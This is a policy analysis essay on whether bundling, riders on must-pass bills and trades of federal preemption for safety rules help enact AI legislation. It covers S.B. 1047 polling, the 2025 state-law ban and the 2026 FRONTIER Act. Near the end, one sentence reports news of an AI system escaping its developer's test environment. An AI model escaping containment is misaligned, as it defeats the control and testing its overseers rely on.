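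In *Economic and behavioural policy coupling has divergent effects on electric vehicle adoption*, Günther, van der Kam and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a sweetener, pairing an unpopular measure with a popular one. They asked 1,589 people in Mexico, South Africa, the UK and the US to evaluate packages that could include a carbon tax and a label showing a product's climate impact. A high tax cut the odds of support by 83%, and a mandatory label raised them by 65%. If neither measure changes the other's effect, a package with both still has odds of support about 72% lower than a package with neither, so the label offsets only a little of the tax's effect.

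People may also accept a package and still want to break it up. In *Examining public support for comprehensive policy packages to tackle unhealthy food environments*, respondents could reject a package and choose just one of its measures. Average support for the packages was 65.4%, yet respondents chose the single measure in 46.6% of their choices, and about a third did so nearly every time. Legislators have the same option when someone calls a separate vote, so a poll that offers only the whole package can overstate how safe it is from being split up.

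### Adding a measure that one side dislikes

Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024) report the least encouraging results in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*. In 2021 they randomly assigned 2,521 US adults to five groups. One group rated four climate policies, such as a carbon tax with rebates and a clean-electricity requirement. The other four groups rated the same policies with something added. Ratings ran from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support).

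| Addition | Change in average support | Change by ideology |
|---|---|---|
| A pause on new environmental regulations | −0.08 | Liberals −0.12, conservatives about 0 |
| A social justice measure | −0.05 | Conservatives −0.09, liberals −0.01 |
| Better roads, bridges and railways | −0.01 | No significant change |
| Economic redistribution | 0.00 | No significant change |

The two negative effects are statistically significant but not huge. A change of 0.08 is about a quarter of the distance between "slightly support" and "slightly oppose".

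The pause on regulation did not attract conservatives, the group it was meant to win over. People who called themselves somewhat conservative liked the package less than climate policy alone. The package halved the gap in support between liberals and conservatives, but only because liberals became less supportive. A sponsor who judged it by how evenly the two sides supported it would have mistaken it for a success.

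Infrastructure is the closest this experiment has to a consensus measure, since both parties like it, but adding it did not increase support for the package. One possible reason is that respondents had no reason to think they would lose their roads by rejecting the package. People give little weight to an addition they expect to get anyway, and the same applies to a popular AI rule that can pass alone.

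Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes had reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* (2020), a conjoint study. According to Marshall and colleagues, that study found that some economically progressive additions raised Democrats' support for climate policy without lowering Republicans' support. Marshall and colleagues tested similar additions, including a public health insurance option and higher taxes on households earning over $400,000. Liberal support rose and conservative support fell by less, but neither change was large enough to rule out chance. The evidence on economic additions is therefore mixed, though neither team found that they did much harm.

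An addition to a policy can also change how people see the person proposing it. *Disagreement Spillovers* (Bonomi, 2024) reports experiments with about 6,500 US adults. In the main experiment, people read a speaker's argument for or against joining a Pacific trade agreement, and some also read the speaker's position on abortion. When the speaker favoured the agreement, support for it among people who disagreed with the speaker about abortion was 13 points lower than among people who read the trade argument alone, and 11 points lower than among people who read nothing. Disagreement about abortion also made the argument against the agreement about 20 points less persuasive. Agreeing with the speaker about abortion brought no significant gain.

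The effect disappeared when the two statements came from different sources, so readers were probably reacting to the speaker. Bonomi tested messages, not bills, and audit rules are much less emotive than abortion. I expect a package of technical duties to avoid most of this problem, but a coalition that campaigns for AI safety alongside a divisive social cause might not.

### Why the results differ

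The studies used different baselines. Milkman and colleagues compared a combined bill with each of its parts. Marshall and colleagues compared a package with climate policy alone and never measured support for the additions by themselves. Suppose, hypothetically, that 65% of people support a climate policy, 40% support a pause on regulation and 55% support the two together. Bundling then lowers support by ten points compared with the climate policy alone, but raises it by fifteen compared with the pause alone.

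An AI package can have the same two effects. If adding liability to an incident-reporting bill lowers the bill's support from 80% to 60%, liability may still be more likely to pass than it would be alone.

The packages also differed in whether they offset people's losses. Each forest bill offset the other's losses, and Fesenfeld's subsidies gave people something in return for a tax. Pausing regulation did nothing about the cost of a carbon tax, and it gave liberals a new reason to object. Marshall and colleagues suggest that loss aversion may explain their result too, because people who dislike an addition react to it more strongly than people who like it. Loss aversion can therefore reduce support for a package that introduces losses, even though it can increase support for one that hides them.

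### What AI surveys can add

The conjoint experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* involved 14,239 people in seven countries. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation. That gap was about four times as large as the gaps based on who writes the rules and whether the rules are national or international. Even the less popular options scored above the midpoint of the support scale.

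This suggests that a safety purpose makes an AI proposal more attractive, but it can't show whether packaging does. Every proposal had a purpose, a regulator and a level of government, so respondents never compared a package with one of its parts. The design also treated safety and innovation as alternatives, whereas real bills often include both. California's S.B. 1047, for example, combined safety duties with a public computing platform for AI research. A direct test would randomly assign people to see incident reporting alone, liability alone or both, and compare their support.

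Polls on S.B. 1047 asked about both the bill and its parts. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours regulation, surveyed 1,000 Californians in July 2024. In AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), 59% supported the bill and 20% opposed it. Support for its eight main parts ranged from 53% for a new state oversight division to 74% for safety measures, and at most 13% opposed any one part. Liability for catastrophic harm, one of the measures companies fought hardest, had 70% support.

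More people opposed the whole bill than opposed any one of its parts. Opponents' arguments could account for the entire difference, because only the question about the whole bill included them. The result is therefore not clear evidence that packaging reduces support.

In early August, 65% of respondents in AIPI's *Poll* supported the bill, and at least 80% supported each of four named parts, including liability. Few respondents wanted a narrower bill; 16% wanted to remove the oversight division, and 17% agreed with a proposal from Anthropic to hold companies liable only after a catastrophe.

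Within a week, a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, produced a very different result, with 28% support (Rosenblatt, 2024, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*). Respondents were told that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they disobeyed orders from "state bureaucrats". According to The American Prospect, the bill applied only to developers spending more than $100 million on training a model. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, said the question "describes a made-up bill no one is authoring". The Chamber replied that the question came from the bill's language on penalties.

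AIPI then wrote a poll with Dean Ball, a researcher who was sceptical of AI regulation. The resulting poll, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, is probably the best guide to opinion on the bill, because people on both sides agreed on the wording.

| Poll, 2024 | What the question described | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | Safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm, with arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
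| Rosenblatt, August | A new state agency, fines on small startups and companies leaving California | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI with Ball, September | Safety protocols, audits, a state board and lawsuits, with arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

These polls were not a randomised test of wording, since their samples and dates differed. But support differed by 37 points between two polls of about 1,000 Californians taken in the same fortnight, a gap far too large for sampling error to explain. Other polls found more support. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported that 80% of registered voters nationwide wanted the governor to sign the bill, but the group co-sponsored it and its announcement did not include the poll question.

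Broad bills are especially open to this because each side can choose which parts to describe. The Chamber's question left out safety testing, and AIPI's July question left out the new oversight division, which was the least popular part. Fesenfeld warned that politicians, journalists and interest groups do the same in real debates, so support for a package may be different there than in a survey that lists every part.

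The draft Great American AI Act pairs safety duties with preemption of state laws. But the Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026), which announced polls in the two sponsors' districts, described the bill as one that would block state laws on AI development.

### From voters to legislators

Even a well-worded poll is a weak guide to whether a package will pass. In a July 2024 AIPI poll, 52% of respondents wanted Governor Gavin Newsom to sign S.B. 1047 and 14% wanted him to veto it. Legislators supported the bill by wider margins. An early version passed the Senate by 32 votes to 1, and the Assembly's initial count on the later version was 41 to 9. The bill failed because one official, Newsom, vetoed it.

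Legislators also had plenty of room to ignore voters' views on the bill. When asked how a representative's support for it would affect their vote, 47% of voters said it would make no difference, 38% said they would be more likely to vote for that person, and 16% said less likely. However, people's predictions about their own votes are unreliable.

Legislators often bundle measures to win the votes of particular colleagues, whatever the public thinks of the result. Marshall and colleagues give the example of the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which included provisions for oil and gas producers to gain the support of moderate Democrats such as Senator Joe Manchin. The sponsor of an AI bill might sensibly accept a ten-point fall in public support to win over a committee chair who could block it. Legislators may also reject a popular compromise if they fear their party's primary voters, who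 can react quite differently from the public as a whole.

The experiments on loss aversion are also hard to apply to people who represent a particular place. Participants in the forest study had no stake in either community, but a legislator whose district loses 100 jobs is unlikely to feel compensated by 125 new jobs in another district.

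## Does attaching AI measures to must-pass bills get them enacted?

Attaching an AI measure to a must-pass bill often works if the committees responsible for the subject already accept the measure. Congress has passed several AI provisions this way, mostly on the military's own use of AI. Preemption of state AI laws, which divided Republicans from each other as well as from Democrats, failed on two must-pass bills in 2025. Older research on Congress helps explain the difference, but its headline numbers overstate how likely riders are to be enacted.

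### Which measures get a ride

Krutz (2001), in *Hitching a Ride*, studied omnibus bills in Congress from 1949 to 1994. To qualify, a bill had to be unusually long and cover at least three major policy areas. Krutz reports that over 98% of 242 such bills became law. (Counts elsewhere in the book add up to 164 bills, so the exact number is unclear.)

Krutz also followed 3,190 bills that Congress seriously considered between 1979 and 1994, judged by their coverage in the *CQ Almanac*, a yearly record of Congress. Leaders attached 511 of them (16%) to omnibus bills, and 98% of those became law, compared with 28% of the bills that were not attached. Health and defence supplied the most attachments, while space, science and technology together supplied 14.

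A statistical model then estimated what made attachment more likely. For a bill that would otherwise have the average 16% chance, Krutz's estimates work out roughly as follows:

| Feature of the bill | Chance of attachment |
|---|---|
| The president opposed it | 61% |
| Some members of Congress opposed it | 43% |
| It was on the majority party's agenda | 40% |
| A member of the majority party sponsored it | 29% |
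| It got far more coverage than average (by one standard deviation) | 1% |

Leaders therefore seem to have used omnibus bills for measures that would struggle alone. An omnibus bill usually has a popular core that draws most of the attention, and busy members look less closely at the rest. This tactic works badly for a measure that everyone is already watching. Krutz thinks leaders avoided attaching very prominent bills because members and the president would resent losing their usual say over them.

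In *Just How Unorthodox?*, Reynolds and Hanson (2023) describe a more consensual process. They found 235 non-spending measures that Congress had added to omnibus spending laws from 2007 to 2016. Members had already introduced 94% of these as separate bills. Reynolds and Hanson also interviewed ten people in 2019, mostly congressional staff.

The interviewees said party leaders make the final choice but rarely add anything without approval from the committees that handle the subject. Staff call this approval a "Four Corners" agreement because the senior Republican and senior Democrat on the relevant committee in each chamber must all agree. One former Republican leadership aide said measures that got in almost always did so because "the authorizers were on board with it".

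The additions had slightly less bipartisan support than new laws overall. On a scale where 1 means a bill's cosponsors are evenly split between the parties and 0 means they all come from one party, the additions averaged 0.32 and all new laws averaged 0.38. A House committee aide said that each of the four corners usually gets one big item that the others dislike, and the negotiators then trade smaller ones.

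These findings conflict less than they first appear to. Krutz counted a bill as opposed if the *Almanac* described any real opposition to it. Reynolds and Hanson describe small public lands bills that committee leaders in both parties supported but a few senators kept filibustering, so the committees looked for a must-pass bill to attach them to. Krutz's method would count such a bill as opposed, even though Reynolds and Hanson treat it as bipartisan. The two studies also cover different decades and kinds of bill, which may explain some of the contrast.

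Presidents presumably signed so many omnibus bills containing provisions they disliked because they wanted the rest of the bill more. But attaching a measure doesn't help if one of the four corners wants it removed, since that person can usually get it taken out before anyone votes.

Neither study shows that a sponsor who asks to attach a measure to a must-pass bill has a 98% chance of success. Suppose 100 sponsors ask, leaders accept the 16 measures that won't lose the package any votes, and all 16 become law. Every attached measure would succeed, but the average sponsor would have had a 16% chance, and some of the 16 might have passed alone. Reynolds and Hanson acknowledge that they can't compare the added measures with the ones leaders turned down, because no list of those exists. Their method also misses any measure that is added to an early version of a bill but removed before the final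 one, as the ban on state AI laws was.

### The 2025 ban on state AI laws

A ban that began in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in May 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decision systems for ten years. Republicans put it in the budget bill that contained President Trump's tax cuts, and the House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214, without a separate floor vote on the ban.

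Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known the ban was in it and would have voted no. In a post quoted in Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban on state*, she called "tying states hands" on AI "potentially dangerous". The bill passed by one vote, so her vote alone could have defeated it, though leaders would probably have dropped the ban or found another vote first.

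The Senate took up the bill through reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending laws that lets the majority pass a bill without the 60 votes normally needed to end debate. Republicans had only 53 seats. But under the Byrd rule, any senator can challenge a provision in a reconciliation bill if its effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy aim. A plain ban on state AI laws would probably have failed that test.

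Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition of certain federal broadband grants, which states could get only if they stopped enforcing their AI laws. The first version of the condition seemed to put the government's whole $42 billion broadband programme at risk. After talks with the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, Cruz tied the condition to $500 million in new money. Opponents argued that the wording still threatened older grants. The rewrite kept the ban in the bill but also made it look like a threat to rural internet access.

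Reconciliation creates a second problem for a contested rider because senators can keep offering amendments after the time for debate runs out. They vote on these one after another, often all night, and Senate leaders can't simply refuse a vote to strike a provision, as House leaders can.

According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, opponents of the ban needed four Republican votes to strike it if every Democrat voted with them. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had written to Majority Leader John Thune asking him to remove the ban, and Senators Rand Paul and Josh Hawley reportedly signed the letter too. Two more Republicans had expressed concerns. Opponents still feared that Thune would restore the ban after they struck it.

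Cruz tried to win Blackburn over, and on 29 June they agreed to cut the ban to five years and to exempt state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness. Tennessee had passed a voice and likeness law to protect musicians from AI imitations. But the exempted laws still could not place too heavy a burden on AI systems. According to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, suggested that this condition could lead to a lot of litigation. TechNet, an industry association, supported the new text.

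Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day, saying it could let large technology companies go on exploiting children and artists. The exemptions were a weak incentive because they offered her supporters nothing new. Tennessee already had its law, and the deal would have let the state keep it only if a court found the burden acceptable. For someone who cared mainly about child safety and artists' rights, no ban was still better than the compromise.

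Early on 1 July, senators voted 99 to 1 to strike the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes the ban as the top priority for technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. Hours later the Senate passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie.

Far fewer senators opposed the ban than the 99 to 1 vote implies. Cruz himself voted to strike it. Once Blackburn left the deal, its backers were probably going to lose, so they had little reason to go on record defending an unpopular provision. Opponents had needed four Republicans, which suggests the vote would have been close if the deal had held.

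The separate vote on an amendment still mattered a lot because it let Republicans remove the ban and keep the tax cuts. Without it, Blackburn and Hawley would have had to accept the ban or vote against their president's main bill, and most Republicans in that position would have accepted the ban.

Other pressures worked against the ban. Seventeen Republican governors had asked Congress to drop it, and conservatives disagreed about whether states should regulate AI while Congress did nothing. Leaders were trying to finish the bill by 4 July and may have been glad to remove a distraction. They might have removed the ban even if Senate rules had let them avoid a vote on it, but the certainty of a vote made the opponents' threat credible.

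### Why the next defence bill left preemption out

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025, this time by seeking to attach it to the defence bill for fiscal year 2026. The bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so they needed support from some Democrats. But senior members negotiate the final text in private, and both chambers then usually vote on it without amendments. Opponents might have had no chance to remove preemption once it was in the text, so they concentrated on keeping it out.

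The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, led the late push with Republican leaders' support. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that members of the defence committees in both chambers resisted. Semafor's *Democrats fighting to preserve states’ ability to regulate AI* (2025) reported that one of them was Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee. Reed was one of what Reynolds and Hanson's interviewees called the four corners. In early December, Thune said "Both sides are kind of dug in", and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise announced that the bill would not include preemption.

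Reynolds and Hanson's interviews make this result unsurprising. Leaders told them they wanted additions that Congress had long known about and studied. A Senate Democratic leadership aide said of sponsors who turn up the day before, "you're too late". Preemption had already lost badly in July, and its backers had no agreed text. But timing may not have decided the outcome, because most Democrats objected to preemption itself. A version they liked might have been added late, and in 2026 some members of Congress tried to write one by offering safety rules in exchange for preemption.

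Congress did pass other AI measures in the same bill, which Trump signed in December 2025. It told the Pentagon to:

- create a common way of assessing the AI models it uses
- set up a committee to study more advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence
- write security requirements for the AI it buys
- keep models from the Chinese company DeepSeek off its systems

The law also restricted American investment in Chinese AI and semiconductor companies. Most of these provisions concern how the Pentagon uses and buys AI, which falls within the defence committees' responsibilities. None requires frontier developers in general to publish a safety framework or report serious accidents.

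The investment rules came from outside that area and took several attempts. In 2023 the Senate added an earlier version to its defence bill by 91 votes to 6. Patrick McHenry, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, objected to the approach, so negotiators left it out despite the Senate vote. McHenry retired from Congress in January 2025, and the new chair helped write a version the committee could accept.

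In 2025, the Senate's version of the defence bill contained the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China. The chipmaker Nvidia lobbied against the measure, and negotiators removed it from the final text. Negotiators can do this without another vote on the measure, even after one chamber has passed it.

### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

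Members of both parties have seen the next defence bill as a way to enact AI policy. Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported in March that Senator Adam Schiff was considering using it to limit the military's use of AI. By early December 2026, Congress had still not finished the bill, and its passage was less certain than its sponsors had hoped.

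Senate Democrats voted against opening debate on the defence policy bill in July because of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). The motion got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. A week later the House passed its version by only 216 to 212. Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026) reports that House Republicans also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a disputed bill on voter identification, before sending the defence bill to the Senate. Backers of the AI measures had no control over either dispute.

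Three bills on chip exports are the most prominent AI candidates for attachment to must-pass bills. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a role in decisions on exporting AI chips and ban sales of the most advanced ones to China for 18 months. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act would require companies to track their chips abroad. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article reproduced by Senator Jim Banks' office, said in July that all three would be in the Senate manager's amendment, a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill put together. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved versions of each with bipartisan support, though the technology industry opposed them.

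Inclusion in the manager's amendment does little for a measure unless the Senate takes up the bill. POGO (2026), a government watchdog group, noted in September that the Senate might go straight into negotiations with the House using only its committee's text. Supporters of the chip bills would then need the negotiators to add those bills.

Their chances improved in the autumn because of a scandal at Nvidia. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Members of both parties then called for tighter export controls in the defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures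 for Defense Bill* (2026). His committee handles export controls, so this was the kind of approval that Reynolds and Hanson's interviewees described. If the bills pass, the scandal will be at least part of the reason.

**Online safety.** The Senate manager's amendment also includes a bill from Hawley and Senator Richard Durbin that would make it easier for victims of child sexual exploitation to sue online platforms. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported in November that supporters still hoped to pass it as part of the defence bill. Durbin, who was about to retire, urged Congress to finish the defence bill before the session ended.

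Mollenkamp also describes a bill that shows why sponsors want to attach their measures to must-pass bills. It would let people sue over sexual images of them made with AI without their consent. The Senate passed it as a standalone bill in January 2026, but the House had not taken it up by mid-November. House leaders can ignore a standalone bill for a whole session, but they eventually have to deal with the defence bill.

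Competitors can break antitrust law by sharing information or agreeing on limits, and AI companies say this makes it harder to cooperate on safety. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a separate bill that Schiff and Banks introduced in July, addresses the same problem. According to an industry endorsement published by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), the bill would let companies work together on risks such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI.

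An amendment that Representative Bob Latta filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) contains a narrow exemption of this kind. A company that received information could use it only for AI security and would need internal controls to prevent other uses. If sued, the company would have to prove that it qualified.

AI companies have also asked for a much broader exemption, which would let them slow down development together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's reply, which implies the companies want to keep out competitors. The narrow exemption should be a good candidate for a rider because it has sponsors in both parties and both chambers. But the dispute over the broad one has drawn attention to the subject, which Krutz's results suggest hurts its chances. Congress had not enacted any exemption by early December.

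The session ends in early January, and any bill that has not passed by then has to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers. Supporters of chip controls have allies in both parties, so they can probably wait, which gives them less reason to accept a bad trade in December.

### What the method costs

Riders get less public scrutiny than separate bills. When a reporter asked Senator Robert Byrd in 1998 whether he knew what was in that year's omnibus spending bill, he replied, "Only God knows what's in this monstrosity." Reynolds and Hanson found that the additions they studied had gone through fewer hearings and other formal committee steps than important laws of the same years. Committee staff told them that private checks, such as confirming a land boundary with the agency that drew the map, can be just as thorough.

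That kind of check is less reassuring for AI because small differences in wording can decide which companies a rule covers or which state laws it overrides. People outside Congress often find these problems first. The Blackburn–Cruz text was public for about a day before the deal collapsed, and in that time critics picked out the clause on burdens. If leaders had put the same text into a defence bill at the last minute, Congress might have passed it before anyone had time to object.

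Bundling also makes it harder for voters to hold members responsible. Krutz points out that a member can defend a vote for an omnibus bill by citing its most popular part, while an election opponent can attack the least popular part. Greene's vote is an extreme case, since she supported a ban that she said she would have opposed. The Senate's separate vote gave voters a clearer but misleading record, because some of the ban's strongest supporters are recorded as opponents.

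Trying to attach a measure can also create opposition that outlasts the attempt. More than 140 civil society groups had joined the campaign against the budget-bill ban, and many of them were ready when preemption returned in November. MacKenzie, in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, credits the "last-minute preemption proposals" with mobilising a powerful coalition of parents, state lawmakers and faith leaders. MacKenzie works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposed preemption and has an interest in saying so. Still, trying to attach preemption to two unrelated bills in six months gave opponents a simple complaint that did not depend on anyone's view of AI. It may also have made later offers of compromise harder to trust.

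People who object to attaching a measure to a must-pass bill sometimes really object to the measure itself. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) argues for a defence bill without the chip controls, but also says the controls would harm the AI chip industry. Someone with that view would presumably oppose them as a separate bill too.

These drawbacks are much smaller for a modest rule that the relevant committees have already examined. If the senior Republicans and Democrats on the House and Senate commerce committees agreed on a federal incident-reporting rule, for example, the defence bill would be a sensible way to pass it. The rule would still have to wait for the defence bill, which in 2026 was held up by arguments about Iran and voter identification.

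## Can federal preemption be traded for safety rules?

By early December 2026, nobody had completed a trade of federal preemption for safety rules, although members of Congress had tried four versions that year. After preemption failed twice as a rider in 2025, its supporters began offering federal safety rules in return for it, which makes the 2026 talks a clear case of issue linkage.

| Package | What supporters of preemption would get | What they would accept in return | Stage reached |
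|---|---|---|---|
| White House and Senator Blackburn | A three-year block on some state AI laws | Online safety rules for children, protection from AI imitations, age checks | Still under negotiation in July, without Trump's endorsement |
| Great American AI Act | A three-year block on state laws about AI development | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, licensed outside auditors | Discussion draft in June |
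| FRONTIER Act | A permanent block on state disclosure, audit and reporting duties for catastrophic risk | Similar duties in federal law, and a power to suspend dangerous models | Introduced in July, under revision in November |
| Senate draft | An override of state AI laws | A duty of care and a power to block unsafe models | No published text by mid-September |

### Online safety for children in return for preemption

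Senator Marsha Blackburn, who abandoned the 2025 compromise within a day, became the White House's main negotiating partner in 2026. The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* set out the terms in June. Congress would block state AI regulation for three years and pass three online safety measures:

- the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which in the Senate's version would make platforms take reasonable steps against harms from features such as endless scrolling
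- the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people from AI-generated imitations of themselves
- a federal requirement for online services to check users' ages

The package would also make certain AI developers address risks before releasing a model. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* that Blackburn's office denied the package involved "blanket preemption".

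Unlike the 2025 compromise, this deal offered Blackburn something new, because KOSA had been stuck for years. Duball (2026) recounts in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* that the Senate passed it in 2024 by 91 votes to 3, as part of another package, and that it then died in the House. White House support might have helped it get past House Republicans.

But the White House could not promise Blackburn what the House would do. In June the House Energy and Commerce Committee produced its own version of KOSA, which left out the duty to take reasonable steps that Blackburn considered essential. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* reported that White House officials also disagreed about how many state laws the deal should preempt.

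The package also drew objections to each half. Child-safety groups, who wanted KOSA, were uncomfortable with preempting state laws. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, objected to the online safety measures. It argued that KOSA would let the Federal Trade Commission hold platforms responsible for lawful speech, and that age checks would effectively end anonymous use of the internet.

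On 20 July Blackburn and Senator Ted Cruz met Trump in the Oval Office and left without his endorsement. Duball notes conflicting reports on whether Cruz was wary of the package's chances or ready to support it. Cruz had planned a Commerce Committee session on AI bills for late July, but it did not take place.

If the deal had passed, it would have done little for people worried about frontier AI. Most of its benefits were for children and artists, and it could have preempted state laws on catastrophic harm.

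### The Great American AI Act

The draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan was a more direct trade because both halves concerned AI development. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) describes what each sponsor gave up. Obernolte, a Republican who had supported the 2025 ban on state AI laws, accepted substantial federal duties for developers. Trahan, a Democrat who had favoured more oversight, accepted broad preemption. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan said she agreed because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

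U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) was a 269-page draft omnibus bill that included a section on liquid cooling. Its safety provisions would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. These developers would also have had to report serious incidents and let licensed outside auditors assess their precautions. Penalties could reach $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

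In return, states would have lost the power for three years to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Trahan's office said the bill would preempt a California law on disclosing training data and would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The bill did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. State attorneys general would have enforced the federal rules instead of their states' own.

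It was unclear how much else the clause would preempt, and this became the main dispute. A law about how people use AI can in practice regulate how companies build it. Bullock compares the clause with one in a federal meat inspection law. California had banned the sale of certain meat, and the Supreme Court held that the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, a state rule on chatbots for children might count as a rule on development if companies could obey it only by retraining the model.

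Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have preempted a Texas law against developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, along with some California privacy rules. It might also have preempted several states' chatbot laws. The draft contained no child-safety rules to replace any of them.

The draft quickly drew opposition. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn the current minimum for state AI laws into a federal maximum. ARI had already started an advertising campaign against preemption in Trahan's home state. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control over AI, but opposed it because of preemption. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* also reported objections from industry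 and labour groups.

Bullock judged the draft's federal safety framework to be the best anyone had proposed, but thought the draft would do more harm than good as written. Someone who supports the safety provisions could reasonably reject the package.

### How the FRONTIER Act narrowed the trade

Seven weeks later, the same sponsors introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), backed by three Republicans and three Democrats. The sponsors kept the draft's provisions on frontier AI and the Commerce Department and rewrote the preemption clause.

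The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from imposing new disclosure, outside audit and incident reporting duties on developers where those duties concern catastrophic risk or serious safety incidents. These are roughly the areas the bill itself regulates. States could still pass laws on child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchases of AI. The bill does not list liability as a preempted subject, and it protects general laws that do not single out AI developers, so states could probably still make developers pay for harm.

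The federal duties depend on a company's size. A developer with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor each year to check that it follows the framework. For companies with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, a licensed organisation would also judge whether the framework is good enough.

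The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that disobeyed could face fines of $10 million a day.

This part of the bill would also benefit developers. On 12 June the administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw a model, which Bullock criticises for giving the company no due process. The FRONTIER Act would make its own emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to give written reasons, and the company could go to court.

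Some critics changed their minds. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had opposed the June draft because its preemption went too far, but it called the new bill "the best proposal (so far)" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*). Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* quotes Bullock calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Encode AI, an advocacy group, thought the new bill was meaningfully better than the draft but said important problems remained.

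Trahan's office chose these reactions, so they don't show how most critics felt. The revision that narrowed preemption also strengthened the audit and reporting rules, and the sponsors introduced the bill in the week that news broke of an AI system escaping its developer's test environment. Still, preemption had been Public Knowledge's central complaint, so narrowing it was probably decisive for that group.

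The new clause is worse for states in one respect, because it has no expiry date. The June draft would have blocked a wide range of laws for three years, whereas the FRONTIER Act would block a small range permanently. The FRONTIER Act's clause is clearly better for a child-safety group, but worse for a state legislator who wants to write stricter audit rules in 2030.

State laws could also be preempted before the federal rules take effect. Developers would have at least a year to publish their first federal framework, but the preemption clause has no delayed start. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, asked Congress to leave state laws in force until the federal replacements are ready. The clause covers "new" duties, so it is not certain that existing state laws would be preempted at all. A sentence setting the start date for preemption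 would solve most of the problem and require little concession from either side.

The bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Targeted News Service reported that on 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow.

### The Senate's larger bargain

The Senate talks involved more powerful people and more contested measures. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the discussions. The negotiators were Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

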